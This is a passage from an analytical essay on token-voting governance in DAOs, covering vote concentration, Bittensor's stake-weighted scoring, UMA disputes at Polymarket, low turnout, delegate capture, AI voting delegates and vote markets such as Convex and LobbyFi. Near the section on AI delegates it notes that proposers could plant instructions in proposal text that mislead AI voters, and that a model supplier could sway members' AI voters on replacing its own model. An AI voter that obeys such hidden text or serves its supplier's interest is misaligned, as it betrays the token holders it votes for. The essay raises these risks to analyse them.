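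Slow growth could also cause concentration, by driving small holders away and leaving whales with more of the votes. To check whether concentration slowed growth, the researchers looked at airdrops, in which a project gives tokens to current or potential users. Voting became less concentrated after airdrops, and estimates based on those changes showed a similar pattern. But free tokens can also attract users and deposits directly, so the check does not isolate the effect of ownership. Better evidence for the model's mechanism comes from tokens that are hard to buy without moving the price. DAOs with such tokens grew faster, but only where the top three voters had less than half of the votes, so a whale might still have needed to buy more tokens.

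Some large holders appear in many DAOs at once. *Concentration in governance control across decentralized finance protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) links addresses that hold the same voting tokens, keeping only the links that passed a statistical test. The influential links persisted and mostly involved institutions or smart contracts that held significant fractions of the token supply across the sampled projects.

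A measure of ownership that covers one DAO at a time misses investors who hold tokens in several. An investor with tokens in both an AI agent project and the company that supplies its model might accept a loss on the agent to help the supplier. But finding the same address among the holders of both tokens does not prove that one party controls those votes, since the address may be a smart contract that stores tokens for thousands of people and never votes.

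### Scoring AI work on Bittensor

Bittensor offers evidence from AI itself rather than from exchanges and lenders. It consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or generating images. Miners do the work and validators score it. Other token holders can place their tokens behind a validator for a share of the earnings. Miners receive 41% of each subnet's new tokens, validators receive 41% and the subnet's owner receives 18%.

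*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes how the network turns scores into payments. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the network collects the validators' scores and finds their stake-weighted median, the score with half of the stake on either side. It reduces scores that stray from the median and pays miners in proportion to the adjusted scores. Validators earn more the closer their scores are to the median.

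Suppose a validator with 60% of the stake gives a miner a score of 0.2 out of 1, while two others, with 25% and 15%, give it 0.8 and 0.9. The stake-weighted median is 0.2. The smaller validators cannot raise it, even if they are right about the quality of the work, and they earn less for disagreeing. The rule can withstand dishonest validators only while they hold less than half of the stake.

Lui and Sun examined daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets had about 90% of the stake, and they had less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority. Stake was less concentrated in subnets that were older or had more wallets.

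These figures probably overstate how concentrated control was, partly because they include miners, who do not score anyone's work. Among validators alone, the top 1% had a median of 66% of the stake. The wallet counts also seem to include many wallets that had already left. Lui and Sun count 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in the largest subnets, but *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) gives a limit of 256 participants per subnet. One per cent of 10,000 wallets is 100, which would be a large part of a subnet with 256 places. Even so, a validator share of 66% makes it hard for smaller validators to outvote the largest.

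Stake also predicted earnings better than performance did. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. Validators' rewards had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.5 with performance.

Lui and Sun had no independent test of quality, however. Their performance score for miners reflects how much validators agree about them, and the score for validators reflects how close they stay to the median. A validator with most of the stake sets that median, so it scores well by definition. The data therefore show that wealth and earnings are correlated, but not how much good AI work goes unrewarded.

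As one remedy, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile of wallet holdings. In their data, this increased the number of wallets that would have to collude to control a typical subnet. But a cap, like quadratic voting, rewards anyone who splits a large holding across wallets, so it would work only if the network could tell which wallets have the same owner.

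Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they have an interest in how Bittensor compares with its rivals. Their data also end the day before a major rule change on 13 February 2025. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among the subnets. The change gave each subnet its own tradable token, and subnets with higher token prices received a larger share of the new tokens. Since November 2025, the allocation has depended instead on how much money investors move into each subnet.

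Maymin, who discloses owning part of a project on Bittensor, counted 128 subnets under the new system in March 2026, which shared about $1.2 million a day. The study records how much investors have staked in each subnet, but not how that stake is divided among wallets, so it cannot show whether control within subnets has become less concentrated. The change replaced a committee of large validators with a market, but people with more money still have more say over which AI work gets funded.

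### How a few holders settle Polymarket's disputes

Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, relies on holders of a separate token, UMA, to settle disputes about what happened. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the outcome stands. If someone objects, the question can go to a vote of UMA holders, who submit their choices in secret and reveal them afterwards. Those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed, and explains that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote is supposed to cost more than the buyer could earn from it.

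That protection is weaker against people who already have the tokens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes. The top 13 had more than 65%, enough to pass a result by themselves.

In March 2025, a Polymarket market asked whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed mineral deal before April. The two sides had not agreed, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, but the market settled on "yes" after a large token holder voted for that answer. *Accord* (2026), which presents a rival system for settling disputes, puts the holder's share of the votes at about 25% and the size of the market at $7 million. Polymarket acknowledged that users had not expected the result, but gave no refunds.

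A quarter of the votes is well short of 65%, which suggests that other voters went along. *SoK* explains why they might. Because UMA penalises those who vote for the losing answer, the safest vote is for whichever answer seems likely to win. When the facts are plain, everyone expects the truth to win and votes for it. But if word gets out that a whale favours another answer, a small holder who votes for the truth risks losing tokens. Secret ballots offer limited protection because voters argue about disputes in an online chatroom, as Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) reports. Bittensor's smaller validators have a similar reason to follow the larger ones, since in both systems large holders influence what everyone else earns by voting.

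The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026. In most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. The newspaper linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. Hart Lambur, who runs UMA, told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets "are generally treated with suspicion", though this does not by itself stop their votes from counting.

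Most rulings nevertheless seem to follow the public evidence. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five language models to settle 259 disputed markets, using only information from before each UMA ruling. Three models agreed with the token holders 88% to 90% of the time, and the other two 71% and 78%. Such agreement would be unlikely if whales routinely imposed false answers. But a disagreement could be the model's mistake or the voters'. The averages also count a $1,000 market the same as a $200 million one, so they can't rule out a whale who votes honestly in nearly every dispute and cheats only in a very profitable one.

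Other disputes are about what a word means, even when the facts are clear. In a market with more than $200 million in trading, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. Zelenskyy then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. UMA holders ruled that it was not. Lambur rejected claims of manipulation, and there may have been none, but the holders had in effect decided what "suit" meant. Token holders who voted on whether an AI agent had followed an instruction to "prefer security repairs" would often have to decide what the instruction meant.

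*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation. UMA holders were still deciding Polymarket's disputes in October 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026).

### Large holders as monitors

Advocates can reply that somebody has to monitor the agent, and that large holders have the strongest reason to do it. Suppose a badly written instruction would reduce the total value of the tokens in Mara's group by 10%, or $1 million. A member with 1,000 tokens would lose $100, which does not justify spending a week reading the agent's records. The holder of 500,000 would lose $50,000 and might pay someone to read them.

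Much of the research on companies finds that large shareholders help to correct managers' failures. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* argues that this benefit mostly disappears in DAOs, which usually have no managers to watch, and that the main conflict is between large and small holders. A DAO with an AI agent may be closer to a company, because the agent and its operators act on the holders' behalf and, like managers, can do so badly. The case for large holders as monitors is therefore probably stronger for an agent than for a token exchange, though this is an inference from research on companies, not a finding about agents.

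The argument also requires that the large holder gain mainly through the token, unlike a UMA voter with a big bet on the answer. The agent's misconduct must also lower the token's price before the holder can sell, which is more likely if the tokens are locked up. Even then, the argument supports large holdings more than it supports extra votes. In Tsoukalas and Falk's model, people with more tokens would work just as hard to inform themselves if every holder had an equal vote. A holder who finds a fault in the agent can also publish it without winning a vote.

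A holder with a very large share has more reason for restraint. But the turning point in the 570-DAO study, an HHI of 0.67, is roughly the result of one holder casting 82% of the votes while each of the others casts very few. The group's agent may then have a careful owner, but the other members cannot outvote that owner.

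## Low turnout and the power of delegates

Premise 4 of the argument for token voting is that enough holders vote, or appoint delegates who do. In the vote on Mara's proposal, the holders of more than 90% of the tokens did neither. Most holders have good reasons not to take part.

### Why small holders leave proposals unread

A member of Mara's group with 1,000 tokens would lose $100 from the badly written instruction described earlier. Finding out that it is harmful might take an evening of reading the proposal, the agent's past awards and perhaps some code. That work prevents the loss only if the member's 1,000 votes change the result. Mara's proposal passed by 70,000 votes, so a member with 1,000 could not have changed it. Even if one proposal in a hundred were close enough for 1,000 votes to decide, the expected gain from studying this one would be $1.

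Economists call this rational ignorance. Staying uninformed is sensible for each person, even when the group loses by it. The bad instruction would cost the holders $1 million in total, enough to pay for many evenings of reading, but a member who does the reading gets only one ten-thousandth of the benefit. An investor who owns thirty tokens to spread risk has even less reason to study any one project.

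Higher turnout does not solve this by itself. Off-chain votes are free to cast, so a group could raise turnout by reminding or paying members to vote, even if none of them had read the proposal.

Cardano is a blockchain whose currency, ada, carries votes. Holders earn rewards for staking ada, but can withdraw them only after assigning their votes to a delegate or to one of two standing options, "always abstain" and "always no confidence". Choosing a delegate therefore takes hardly more effort than choosing to abstain. Yet in late November 2026, holders had assigned 10.4 billion ada to "always abstain" and 5.4 billion to delegates, according to DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Analytics*. Some may abstain for reasons other than indifference. An exchange that keeps ada for its customers, for example, may think it wrong to vote with their money.

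### Three turnout figures for the same votes

*Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) found lower participation and more concentrated votes in DAOs than in companies. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, gives the study's figures: participation averaged 6.3%, and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2% of the votes. The survey also cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals at Uniswap and Compound, a lending service, in which as few as three to five voters could determine most results.

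A turnout figure depends heavily on what it counts. In the 12 most recent Cardano decisions, the delegates who took part typically held about 70% of all the votes that holders had delegated. But holders had delegated only about 15% of circulating ada, so turnout was closer to 10% of the currency. In the six most recent decisions, between 15% and 17% of delegates voted. A project could truthfully advertise 70% turnout even though about 90% of its tokens had no effect on the result.

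### How a quarter of the votes can reverse a result

Low turnout increases the influence of large holders who vote. Fábrega and colleagues give an example in which holders of only half of all tokens vote, and voters other than the large holders favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat it.

Let *W* be the whales' share of all tokens, in per cent. The other voters then have 50 − *W*. Two-thirds of that goes to Yes and one-third to No, so without the whales, Yes leads by (50 − *W*)/3. The whales win if their own votes exceed this lead:

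*W* > (50 − *W*)/3, or *W* > 12.5.

When the whales cast 12.6%, the other voters cast 37.4%, with about 24.9% for Yes and 12.5% for No. The whales' votes raise No to 25.1%, slightly more than Yes.

When everyone else is split two to one against them, the whales need just over a quarter of the votes cast, whatever the turnout. That is about 25% of the supply if every token votes, and about 1.6% if only 6.3% vote. A larger majority against them raises the requirement, but not by much. At three to one, they need a third of the votes cast.

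### The trouble with every quorum

A quorum is supposed to prevent a handful of voters from deciding for everyone. In Mara's group, the quorum is 400,000 votes, and the software company's owner can meet it alone with 500,000 tokens. If nobody else notices a proposal during its week of voting, the owner's votes are enough to pass it.

Raising the quorum to 20% of tokens would stop this, but it would also have blocked Mara's proposal, which attracted 860,000 votes when a 20% quorum requires two million. A high quorum can also reward opponents for not voting. Mara's opponents lost with 380,000 votes Against. If the group had required 800,000 votes, counting those on every side, they could have won by not voting, because the remaining 480,000 votes would have fallen short.

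Cardano had this kind of trouble in 2026 with a proposal to cut the minimum fee that its pools charge from 170 ada to 75. Pools are the operators that confirm entries on the blockchain, and they vote on some changes. The proposal also changed memory limits. DRepTalk's *Cerkoryn submits the 75 ada minimum pool fee cut on its own* reports that delegates and a committee supported this package, but it expired in September because the pools that backed it held 34.5% of the pools' ada, short of the required 51%. A supporter then submitted the fee cut separately, because pools do not vote on a fee cut by itself. It also expired, with 44.2% of the delegates' votes compared with 68.6% for the package, according to DRepTalk's *Cardano proposal to lower the minimum pool fee to 75 ada expires*.

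Cardano's thresholds are shares of the total voting weight rather than of the votes cast, so a delegate who forgets to vote has the same effect as one who votes No. This protects the treasury from a small faction, but it also makes change hard even when most voters want it.

Missing a quorum may be more dangerous when a DAO governs an AI agent than when it governs an exchange. If too few members vote on a fee change, the old fee stays in place, whereas a misbehaving agent that the DAO fails to suspend keeps running, and the harm can grow while members look for more voters. A group could set a low quorum for suspending an agent and a high one for giving it more money or permissions, although the low quorum could let opponents suspend it repeatedly.

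### How delegates drift from holders

Delegation is meant to avoid this trade-off. Tomas had no time for the forum, so he let Mara cast his votes. If enough members do the same, a group can meet a high quorum while only a few people study each proposal. *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* (Fan, Shu and Xie, 2025) cites an estimate that 45% of DAOs allow some form of delegation.

Delegation creates a new risk, delegate capture, in which delegates use other people's votes to benefit themselves or someone who pays or influences them. Capture is more likely when a few delegates collect most of the votes, when their income or investments conflict with the token holders' interests, or when they own few or none of the tokens they vote with.

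Votes tend to go to delegates who are already well known. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) observes that early support and visibility attract further delegations, whether or not the delegate shares the wider community's views. Rational ignorance helps explain this, because picking a familiar name takes less time than comparing delegates' records. In a typical recent Cardano decision, six delegates cast half of the votes.

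Concentrating votes in one delegate can make a group's decisions worse even when that delegate is honest and unusually capable. In the example of Condorcet's theorem, 101 independent voters were each right 60% of the time, and their majority was right about 98% of the time. If they all delegated to an expert who was right 90% of the time, each would have chosen a better judge than themselves, but the group's accuracy would fall to 90%.

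Xia and colleagues cite a proof that no method of delegating on local information alone can improve on direct voting in some groups without doing harm in others. Later theoretical work found the harmful cases unlikely under more realistic assumptions. But in two experiments that the survey describes, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than they would have if everyone had voted. These results compare delegation with full participation, which few DAOs come near. Delegation could do worse than full participation and still improve on a vote that many members skip.

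MakerDAO, the lending organisation, shows how pay affects delegates. From October 2021 it paid those who disclosed their identities and possible conflicts of interest, and called them recognised delegates. Fan and colleagues give the formula for monthly pay in dollars:

12,000 × √(*n*/10,000) × *M*,

where *n* is the number of tokens the delegate votes with, up to a limit of 10,000, and *M* is an adjustment between 0 and 1. A delegate with 2,500 tokens could earn up to $6,000 a month, and one with 10,000 could earn $12,000. The adjustment depended on how often delegates voted and whether they explained their votes. Anyone below 75% on either measure received nothing.

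This rewards attendance and explanation, which holders can easily check, but not good judgement. The square root was meant to help smaller delegates, but it also lets a delegate profit by splitting into two, since two delegates with 5,000 tokens each could earn about $17,000 between them. Requiring delegates to disclose their identities makes splitting harder.

A delegate's other investments can influence their votes more than pay does. One MakerDAO delegate disclosed owning tokens of Aave and Compound, two competing lenders, and a holder objected that "incentives always win". Such a delegate might oppose a lower interest rate at MakerDAO because it would draw borrowers away from Aave. Fund managers who vote their clients' shares have a legal duty to act in the clients' interest, but DAO delegates have no such duty. Delegates can also hide investments at addresses that nobody connects with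 them.

Delegation also separates votes from ownership, removing the protection premise 2 relies on. MakerDAO's token, MKR, is close to what advocates of token voting want. Its holders share the lending profits, and if loans go bad, MakerDAO can create and sell new tokens, which makes existing ones worth less. Yet most delegates had no MKR in the accounts Fan and colleagues could link to them. Those with some held $5,530 worth on average, while the average delegate voted with 4,598 tokens, worth millions of dollars. A delegate with votes and no tokens loses nothing when the price falls, and could rent the votes out.

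### How MakerDAO's delegates voted

To see whether these incentives affected votes, Fan and colleagues examined 280 yes-or-no proposals at MakerDAO from October 2021 to October 2023. They needed a measure of which side was right, and used the token's price:

1. Find the day on which one side passed half of the total votes expected, provided that it gained a substantial number that day.
2. Calculate how much MKR rose or fell that day beyond what the wider crypto market would predict.
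3. If Yes was winning and the price rose, or No was winning and the price fell, classify the proposal as good for the token. In the other two cases, classify it as bad.
4. Count a Yes vote on a good proposal or a No vote on a bad one as correct.

The method's third step oddly classifies a proposal as good if the price falls while No is winning, because the fall suggests that investors wanted the proposal to pass.

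By this measure, delegates voted correctly only 44% of the time. They voted Yes 82% of the time, but the method classified 127 of the 280 proposals as good. They did no better than someone who voted Yes equally often without looking at the proposals, who would have been correct about 47% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems. One day's price movement can have many causes unrelated to a vote on a lending limit, and a rise in price doesn't necessarily mean the decision was good. If the classification is often wrong, even an excellent delegate will score close to half, and its correlation with the opinions people expressed on the forum was only about 0.3.

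Comparisons between delegates are more informative because random classification errors affect all of them. Delegates with more MKR were more often correct, as were those who had previously invested in the tokens under discussion or voted on the same subject. Those who held more tokens whose value conflicted with MKR's were less often correct. A one-standard-deviation increase in a logarithmic measure of MKR holdings was associated with a modest rise, about 2.5%, in the likelihood of a correct vote. These are only associations, but they are consistent with both money at risk and outside ties influencing delegates.

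### Whether holders leave bad delegates

A holder can usually take back delegated votes at any time, and advocates can argue that this keeps delegates honest. Fan and colleagues found some support for the idea. Delegates who voted correctly more often gained more tokens over the following 30 days. A one-standard-deviation improvement in voting accuracy was associated with 1.5 percentage points of extra token growth, which is large compared with the average of about 2%.

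The financial reward was small, though. Fan and colleagues estimate that a delegate who improved this much on all of a month's votes would earn about $236 more the next month. Under the pay formula, a delegate with the average number of tokens and good attendance already earned more than $8,000. An extra $236 would not discourage a delegate with a large investment in a competitor.

The delegates in this study also answered to unusually few people, about four holders each on average. A large holder who has lent out thousands of votes has reason to watch how the delegate uses them, but small holders have as little reason to study a delegate's record as they do to study a proposal.

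The planned departure of two Cardano delegates tested how quickly holders react. By late October 2026, EMURGO, which develops products for Cardano, and its digital wallet, Yoroi, had announced that they would stop serving as delegates on 30 November and would abstain on most requests for treasury money until then. EMURGO asked holders to choose another delegate before the deadline. In mid-November, the two still had about 601 million ada in delegated votes, 11% of the total held by all delegates, according to DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November*.

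EMURGO had lost about 90 million ada since mid-October, nearly all of it by 26 October. It lost only about 1.5 million more over the next two weeks. Yoroi lost about 4% over the whole period. The early drop could have been a response to the announcement or one large holder moving elsewhere. The figures show that by mid-November most holders had not reacted to an explicit request from the delegates themselves, even though such a request is a much clearer signal than a pattern of poor votes. Holders still had two weeks left, so the figures don't show how many ended up without a working delegate.

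A holder's threat to withdraw votes also has little force against a delegate who is about to give them up. EMURGO and Yoroi were both in that position and had a policy of abstaining, but they voted to give a company 9.6 million ada to build an evidence system for police forces. Each described the project as important enough to be an exception, and they may well have been right.

### When delegation spreads power

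Fábrega and colleagues argue that delegation tends to decentralise many DAOs, even though it moves votes from thousands of holders to a few delegates. Their measure groups voters with similar interests, so it counts holders who never vote as a single bloc, which they call the "inactivity whale". Delegation divides this bloc's tokens among people who may disagree with each other. Their argument applies as long as the inactive bloc is larger than any delegate.

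Suppose three members with different views each vote with 10 of a group's 100 tokens, and the holders of the other 70 never vote. The inactive tokens form the largest bloc, with 70% of the total, so the min-entropy is about 0.51. If the inactive holders delegate 50 of their tokens equally among five new delegates who disagree with each other, the group has eight independent voters instead of three. The largest bloc is then the remaining 20 inactive tokens, and the min-entropy rises to 2.32.

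If the 50 tokens all go to one delegate, the score still rises, from 0.51 to 1, because the delegate's bloc is smaller than the inactive bloc was. But that delegate now casts 50 of the 80 votes and can decide every vote alone, whereas before no member could win without another's support. The score improves because the measure counts the inactive bloc as a centralising force, even though people who never vote cannot pass a proposal. Fábrega and colleagues warn that delegation may concentrate power when one delegate receives an overwhelming majority of tokens, but this example shows that it can happen well below that level.

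A group can therefore become harder for outsiders to capture but easier for one insider to control. With 80 tokens voting instead of 30, an outside buyer needs many more tokens to win. But if one delegate casts all the new votes, an attacker could try to win over that person. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* examines 48 well-funded DAOs on Ethereum and finds that delegation, as these DAOs implement it, contributes to the concentration of votes. The effect of delegation depends on how many delegates there are, how much their views differ and how evenly holders divide their tokens among them.

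### AI delegates that reproduce past results

An AI system can read a long proposal in seconds, so it could remove much of the work that makes it rational for members to stay uninformed. If it could study the harmful instruction in Mara's group for ten cents, even a member with an expected gain of $1 would have reason to use it.

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap, Aave and Arbitrum. The system used gpt-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. It collected each proposal's text, the forum discussion, market data and how the voting progressed, then asked the model to choose the option that would most help the organisation's long-term growth. Its choices matched the actual results 92.5% of the time, while human voters who had voted at least five times sided with the winner 76.6% of the time on average.

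The AI voter matched 91.7% of the results even when it had to choose at the start, without the discussion or running totals, so it was not simply copying votes already cast. But most of the proposals were easy to predict, since the winning option typically received 99% of the votes. A program that approved every proposal could also do well on such a record. On the 156 proposals where the winner had no more than 60% of the votes, the AI voter matched the result only 54.2% of the time.

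Even perfect agreement with past results would not show that an AI voter has good judgement, because it would also reproduce every decision that a whale or a captured delegate had pushed through. In the close votes, the system agreed with 67% of individual voters on average, but with only 45% when votes were weighted by tokens. Whether that counts against the system depends on whether one thinks most voters or the holders of most tokens were right.

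Capponi and colleagues also checked token prices after the votes. For yes-or-no proposals to change something, by far the largest group, the price rose after 45.9% of the AI voter's choices and 45.7% of the options that the DAOs adopted. They take this as a sign that the AI voter's decisions are economically sound, but the two figures had to be close because the AI voter and the DAOs made the same choice in 99% of these cases, and neither did better than a coin toss. A more useful test would be to have an AI voter predict measurable consequences before each vote, such as the effect on deposits or complaints, and then compare its predictions with what happened.

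Today's models are far more capable than gpt-4o-mini and might do well on such a test. But in a survey published in May 2026, Xia and colleagues discuss five AI systems for DAO governance, including DAO-AI, and report that no DAO had used any of them for real decisions. They also found no study that measured agreement between AI and human decisions when somebody was trying to manipulate the AI.

### Who controls the delegate's model

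A single AI delegate with thousands of followers would concentrate votes just as a popular human delegate does. Giving each token holder their own AI voter might avoid this. Members of Arbitrum discussed personalised voting agents in 2024, and Vitalik Buterin proposed personal AI voters in 2026. The blockchain project NEAR plans to introduce digital delegates.

A personal AI voter would need information about its owner's preferences, and the owner would need to check that it votes accordingly. But a member who would gain $1 from studying a proposal would gain no more from studying how an AI system voted on it, so most people would probably accept the default settings. The system could refer only important or doubtful questions to its owner, but it would then decide which questions those are.

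Thousands of personal voters could also vote as one bloc. If they run on the same model, they may make the same mistake and lose the independence that the jury theorem requires. Different instructions from each owner would help the voters reflect different values, but would do less to prevent factual errors that come from the model. Xia and colleagues warn that results could reflect the preferences of a few model operators rather than the community's. An operator could change how all of these voters behave with one update, and the blockchain would still record thousands of separate ballots.

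Someone who doesn't control the model could still try to influence it. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read, and in a DAO, the people who want a proposal to pass also write its description. Wording that deceived one AI voter might deceive every other one built on the same model. Human voters can be deceived too, but the same wording is less likely to deceive all of them.

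One possible safeguard is to limit the share of votes that AI systems can cast. Xia and colleagues point out that this requires a reliable way to distinguish AI voters from people and to prevent one operator from posing as many voters, which no current standard guarantees. A group that counts tokens to avoid checking identities would therefore have to check them.

The problem is most serious when the vote concerns an AI agent. Suppose Mara's group considers replacing the model behind its grant agent with a competitor's, and most members use personal voters that run on the existing model. The existing model's supplier would lose a customer if the proposal passed, but it also controls the system that reads the proposal and casts those members' votes, so it could influence the result without owning any tokens.

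## Markets for votes

An outsider who doesn't control any voting software can instead pay token holders for the use of their votes. Premise 5 of the argument for token voting is that nobody can capture the votes cheaply. A few platforms now sell votes at public prices, so this premise can be tested.

### What counts as vote buying

Vote buying means paying for the use of votes without buying the tokens behind them. Someone who buys the tokens also gets the votes, but loses money if the group then makes a bad decision. A lobbyist pays for arguments and meetings, but token holders can still vote the other way. Rewards for voting, such as MakerDAO's payments to delegates, don't depend on which side the voter chooses.

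Event Horizon is harder to classify because holders receive money for their votes, but nobody pays them for a particular result. It pays holders about 15% to delegate their tokens to it. About 200 membership tokens carry one vote each, and the majority of those who take part in a decision directs the whole block of delegated votes. Each membership comes with an AI agent that can explain proposals or vote on the member's behalf. Colebrander and Nave include Event Horizon in their survey of vote buying in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*. They define vote buying as any use of financial incentives to encourage participation, influence outcomes or redirect votes. That definition is broad enough to cover MakerDAO's attendance pay, which doesn't let an outsider choose the result.

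The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black introduced the term "empty voting" to company law for votes held without a matching economic interest. A shareholder can become an empty voter by buying shares and placing an offsetting bet that pays out if their price falls. The shareholder then has votes but no financial interest in the company's success, and would profit from harming it if the bet were large enough. Empty voters in DAOs include members who sell all their tokens after the snapshot, delegates who own none, and people who rent votes. Premise 2, that token holders lose money if the agent does badly, gives no reason to trust any of them.

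### Why a harmful vote can sell for two cents

Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens worth $1 each, and a proposal would destroy 20% of their value. A holder with 1,000 tokens would lose $200 if it passed. But those 1,000 votes matter only if the result is very close, and suppose the chance of that is 1 in 10,000. Voting for the proposal instead of against it then costs the holder, on average,

$200 × 1/10,000 = $0.02.

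Any offer above two cents leaves the holder better off. If 10 million votes are enough to win, the buyer needs 10,000 such holders and could pay them about $200 in total. The proposal destroys $20 million. The sellers bear $2 million of that, or $200 each, even though each decided sensibly, since refusing the money would almost certainly not have prevented the loss. Buying the 10 million tokens instead would have cost $10 million, and the buyer would have lost $2 million when the price fell.

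The calculation assumes that holders care only about their own money, that selling a vote is instant and free, and that nobody reacts to the offer. It also assumes that a tenth of the tokens can win a vote, which is realistic where participation averages about 6%. The weakest assumption is that the chance of casting a decisive vote stays at 1 in 10,000 as the buyer collects votes.

Relaxing these assumptions makes the bribe more expensive. If every holder wanted $5 for the trouble, the buyer would pay $50,000. If every holder were certain of being decisive, each would want the full $200, and the buyer would pay $2 million. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) uses a model like the second case, in which a briber must pay each voter the whole difference between the two outcomes for that voter. Even at $2 million, the buyer pays only a tenth of the damage, because the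 holders of the other 90 million tokens also lose money and receive nothing.

Large holders are a more serious obstacle for the buyer. Someone with 10 million tokens would lose $2 million if the harmful proposal passed and could probably decide the vote alone, so two cents per thousand votes would not tempt them. Concentrated ownership counts against premise 3, but here it protects the other members, unless the large holder is the one who wants the proposal. Opponents who learn of the offer could also outbid the buyer, though each has a reason to let someone else pay. If the group has a timelock, its developers may be able to annul the vote.

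### Paid votes on Curve's rewards

Many people who trade votes do not consider it corruption. There is an established market for votes in Curve, a token exchange that held $1.394 billion in deposits in early July 2026, according to Curve (2026). Curve gives new CRV tokens to people who deposit money in its trading pools, and CRV holders vote on how to divide these rewards among the pools. To vote, they must lock their CRV for up to four years, and longer locks bring more votes. The lock was supposed to reserve the votes for people with a lasting interest in the exchange.

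Convex, a separate project, weakens that link. It collects CRV from many owners, locks it permanently and gives each owner a tradable token. Owners can sell the token whenever they find a buyer, but Convex keeps the votes. Convex holds about 53% of Curve's votes, according to *The Rise of Governance Capitalism* (Noda, 2026).

According to Blockworks' *Convex Finance* (2026), people who lock Convex's token, CVX, for at least 16 weeks decide every two weeks how Convex will vote on Curve's rewards. They can sell these decisions on Votium, an online marketplace. Three of five keyholders must sign the outcome before it takes effect on the blockchain, and one of the five runs Votium. Someone who owns no CRV may therefore vote on Curve's rewards as instructed by a buyer who owns neither CRV nor CVX.

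The buyers are projects that want more of the rewards to go to a particular pool, because rewards attract deposits. If $10,000 paid to voters brings the pool's depositors $12,000 worth of CRV, the project has done better than if it had paid the depositors directly. Hidden Hand, a similar marketplace serving other exchanges, had handled more than $35 million in such payments by the time of Colebrander and Nave's survey. For a 4% fee, holders could let Hidden Hand cast their votes in whatever way earned the most. Hidden Hand began winding down on 31 December 2025, but the trade continued elsewhere. Alea Research (2026) records a proposal to move one of Hidden Hand's payment programmes to a competitor, Votemarket.

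Participants have reasons to regard these payments as legitimate. The offers are public, any project can make one, and the money goes to the holders rather than to an insider. The vote divides up a rewards budget, so paying for a share of it resembles buying advertising space more than bribing a legislator. In *DAO Discussion*, a thread on the Arbitrum DAO forum, a delegate cites Curve and Convex as proof that renting out votes has long been normal in crypto, and predicts that any token that carries power will eventually be rented out.

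The comparison with advertising is weaker when other members bear the cost. Every new CRV token dilutes the existing ones, so a holder who never sells a vote still pays for rewards that go to the highest bidder instead of the most useful pool. Colebrander and Nave point out that richer projects also have an advantage.

Convex can also use its votes on Curve's other decisions. In December 2025, Curve's members voted 54.46% to 45.54% to reject a grant of 17.4 million CRV, worth about $6.2 million, for the team that maintains its code. According to Noda, addresses linked to Convex and another project, Yearn, cast nearly 90% of the votes against the grant. Even if nobody bought votes on the grant, votes that Convex had gathered by offering CRV owners better returns helped to decide whether the exchange's programmers would be paid.

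The Curve model would be a poor fit for some of an AI agent's decisions. If token holders voted on which projects Mara's grant agent should fund, applicants could bid for their votes. An applicant seeking a $5,000 grant might promise voters $4,000 of it and beat one who planned to spend the whole grant on repairing software. The agent would carry out the vote, and most of the money would go to token holders.

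### What five ether bought at Arbitrum

Votes on rewards are a special case. LobbyFi, a platform active at Arbitrum by early 2025, sells votes on general proposals and elections. Holders of the ARB token govern Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum.

Token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi in return for a share of the income, and can withdraw them at any time. LobbyFi sells the combined votes separately for each proposal. In an instant sale, one buyer pays a fixed price for the whole block. In an auction, people bid for the options they support, and the option with the highest total gets every vote. If the bids don't reach a minimum, LobbyFi abstains, which still counts toward the proposal's quorum.

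The LobbyFi team chooses which proposals to sell votes on and sets the prices. If a proposal has a clear beneficiary, the price is generally 1% of the expected gain. Otherwise, the team tries to charge less than the cost of borrowing the tokens. If the team considers a proposal harmful, it can refuse to sell votes and vote against the proposal instead.

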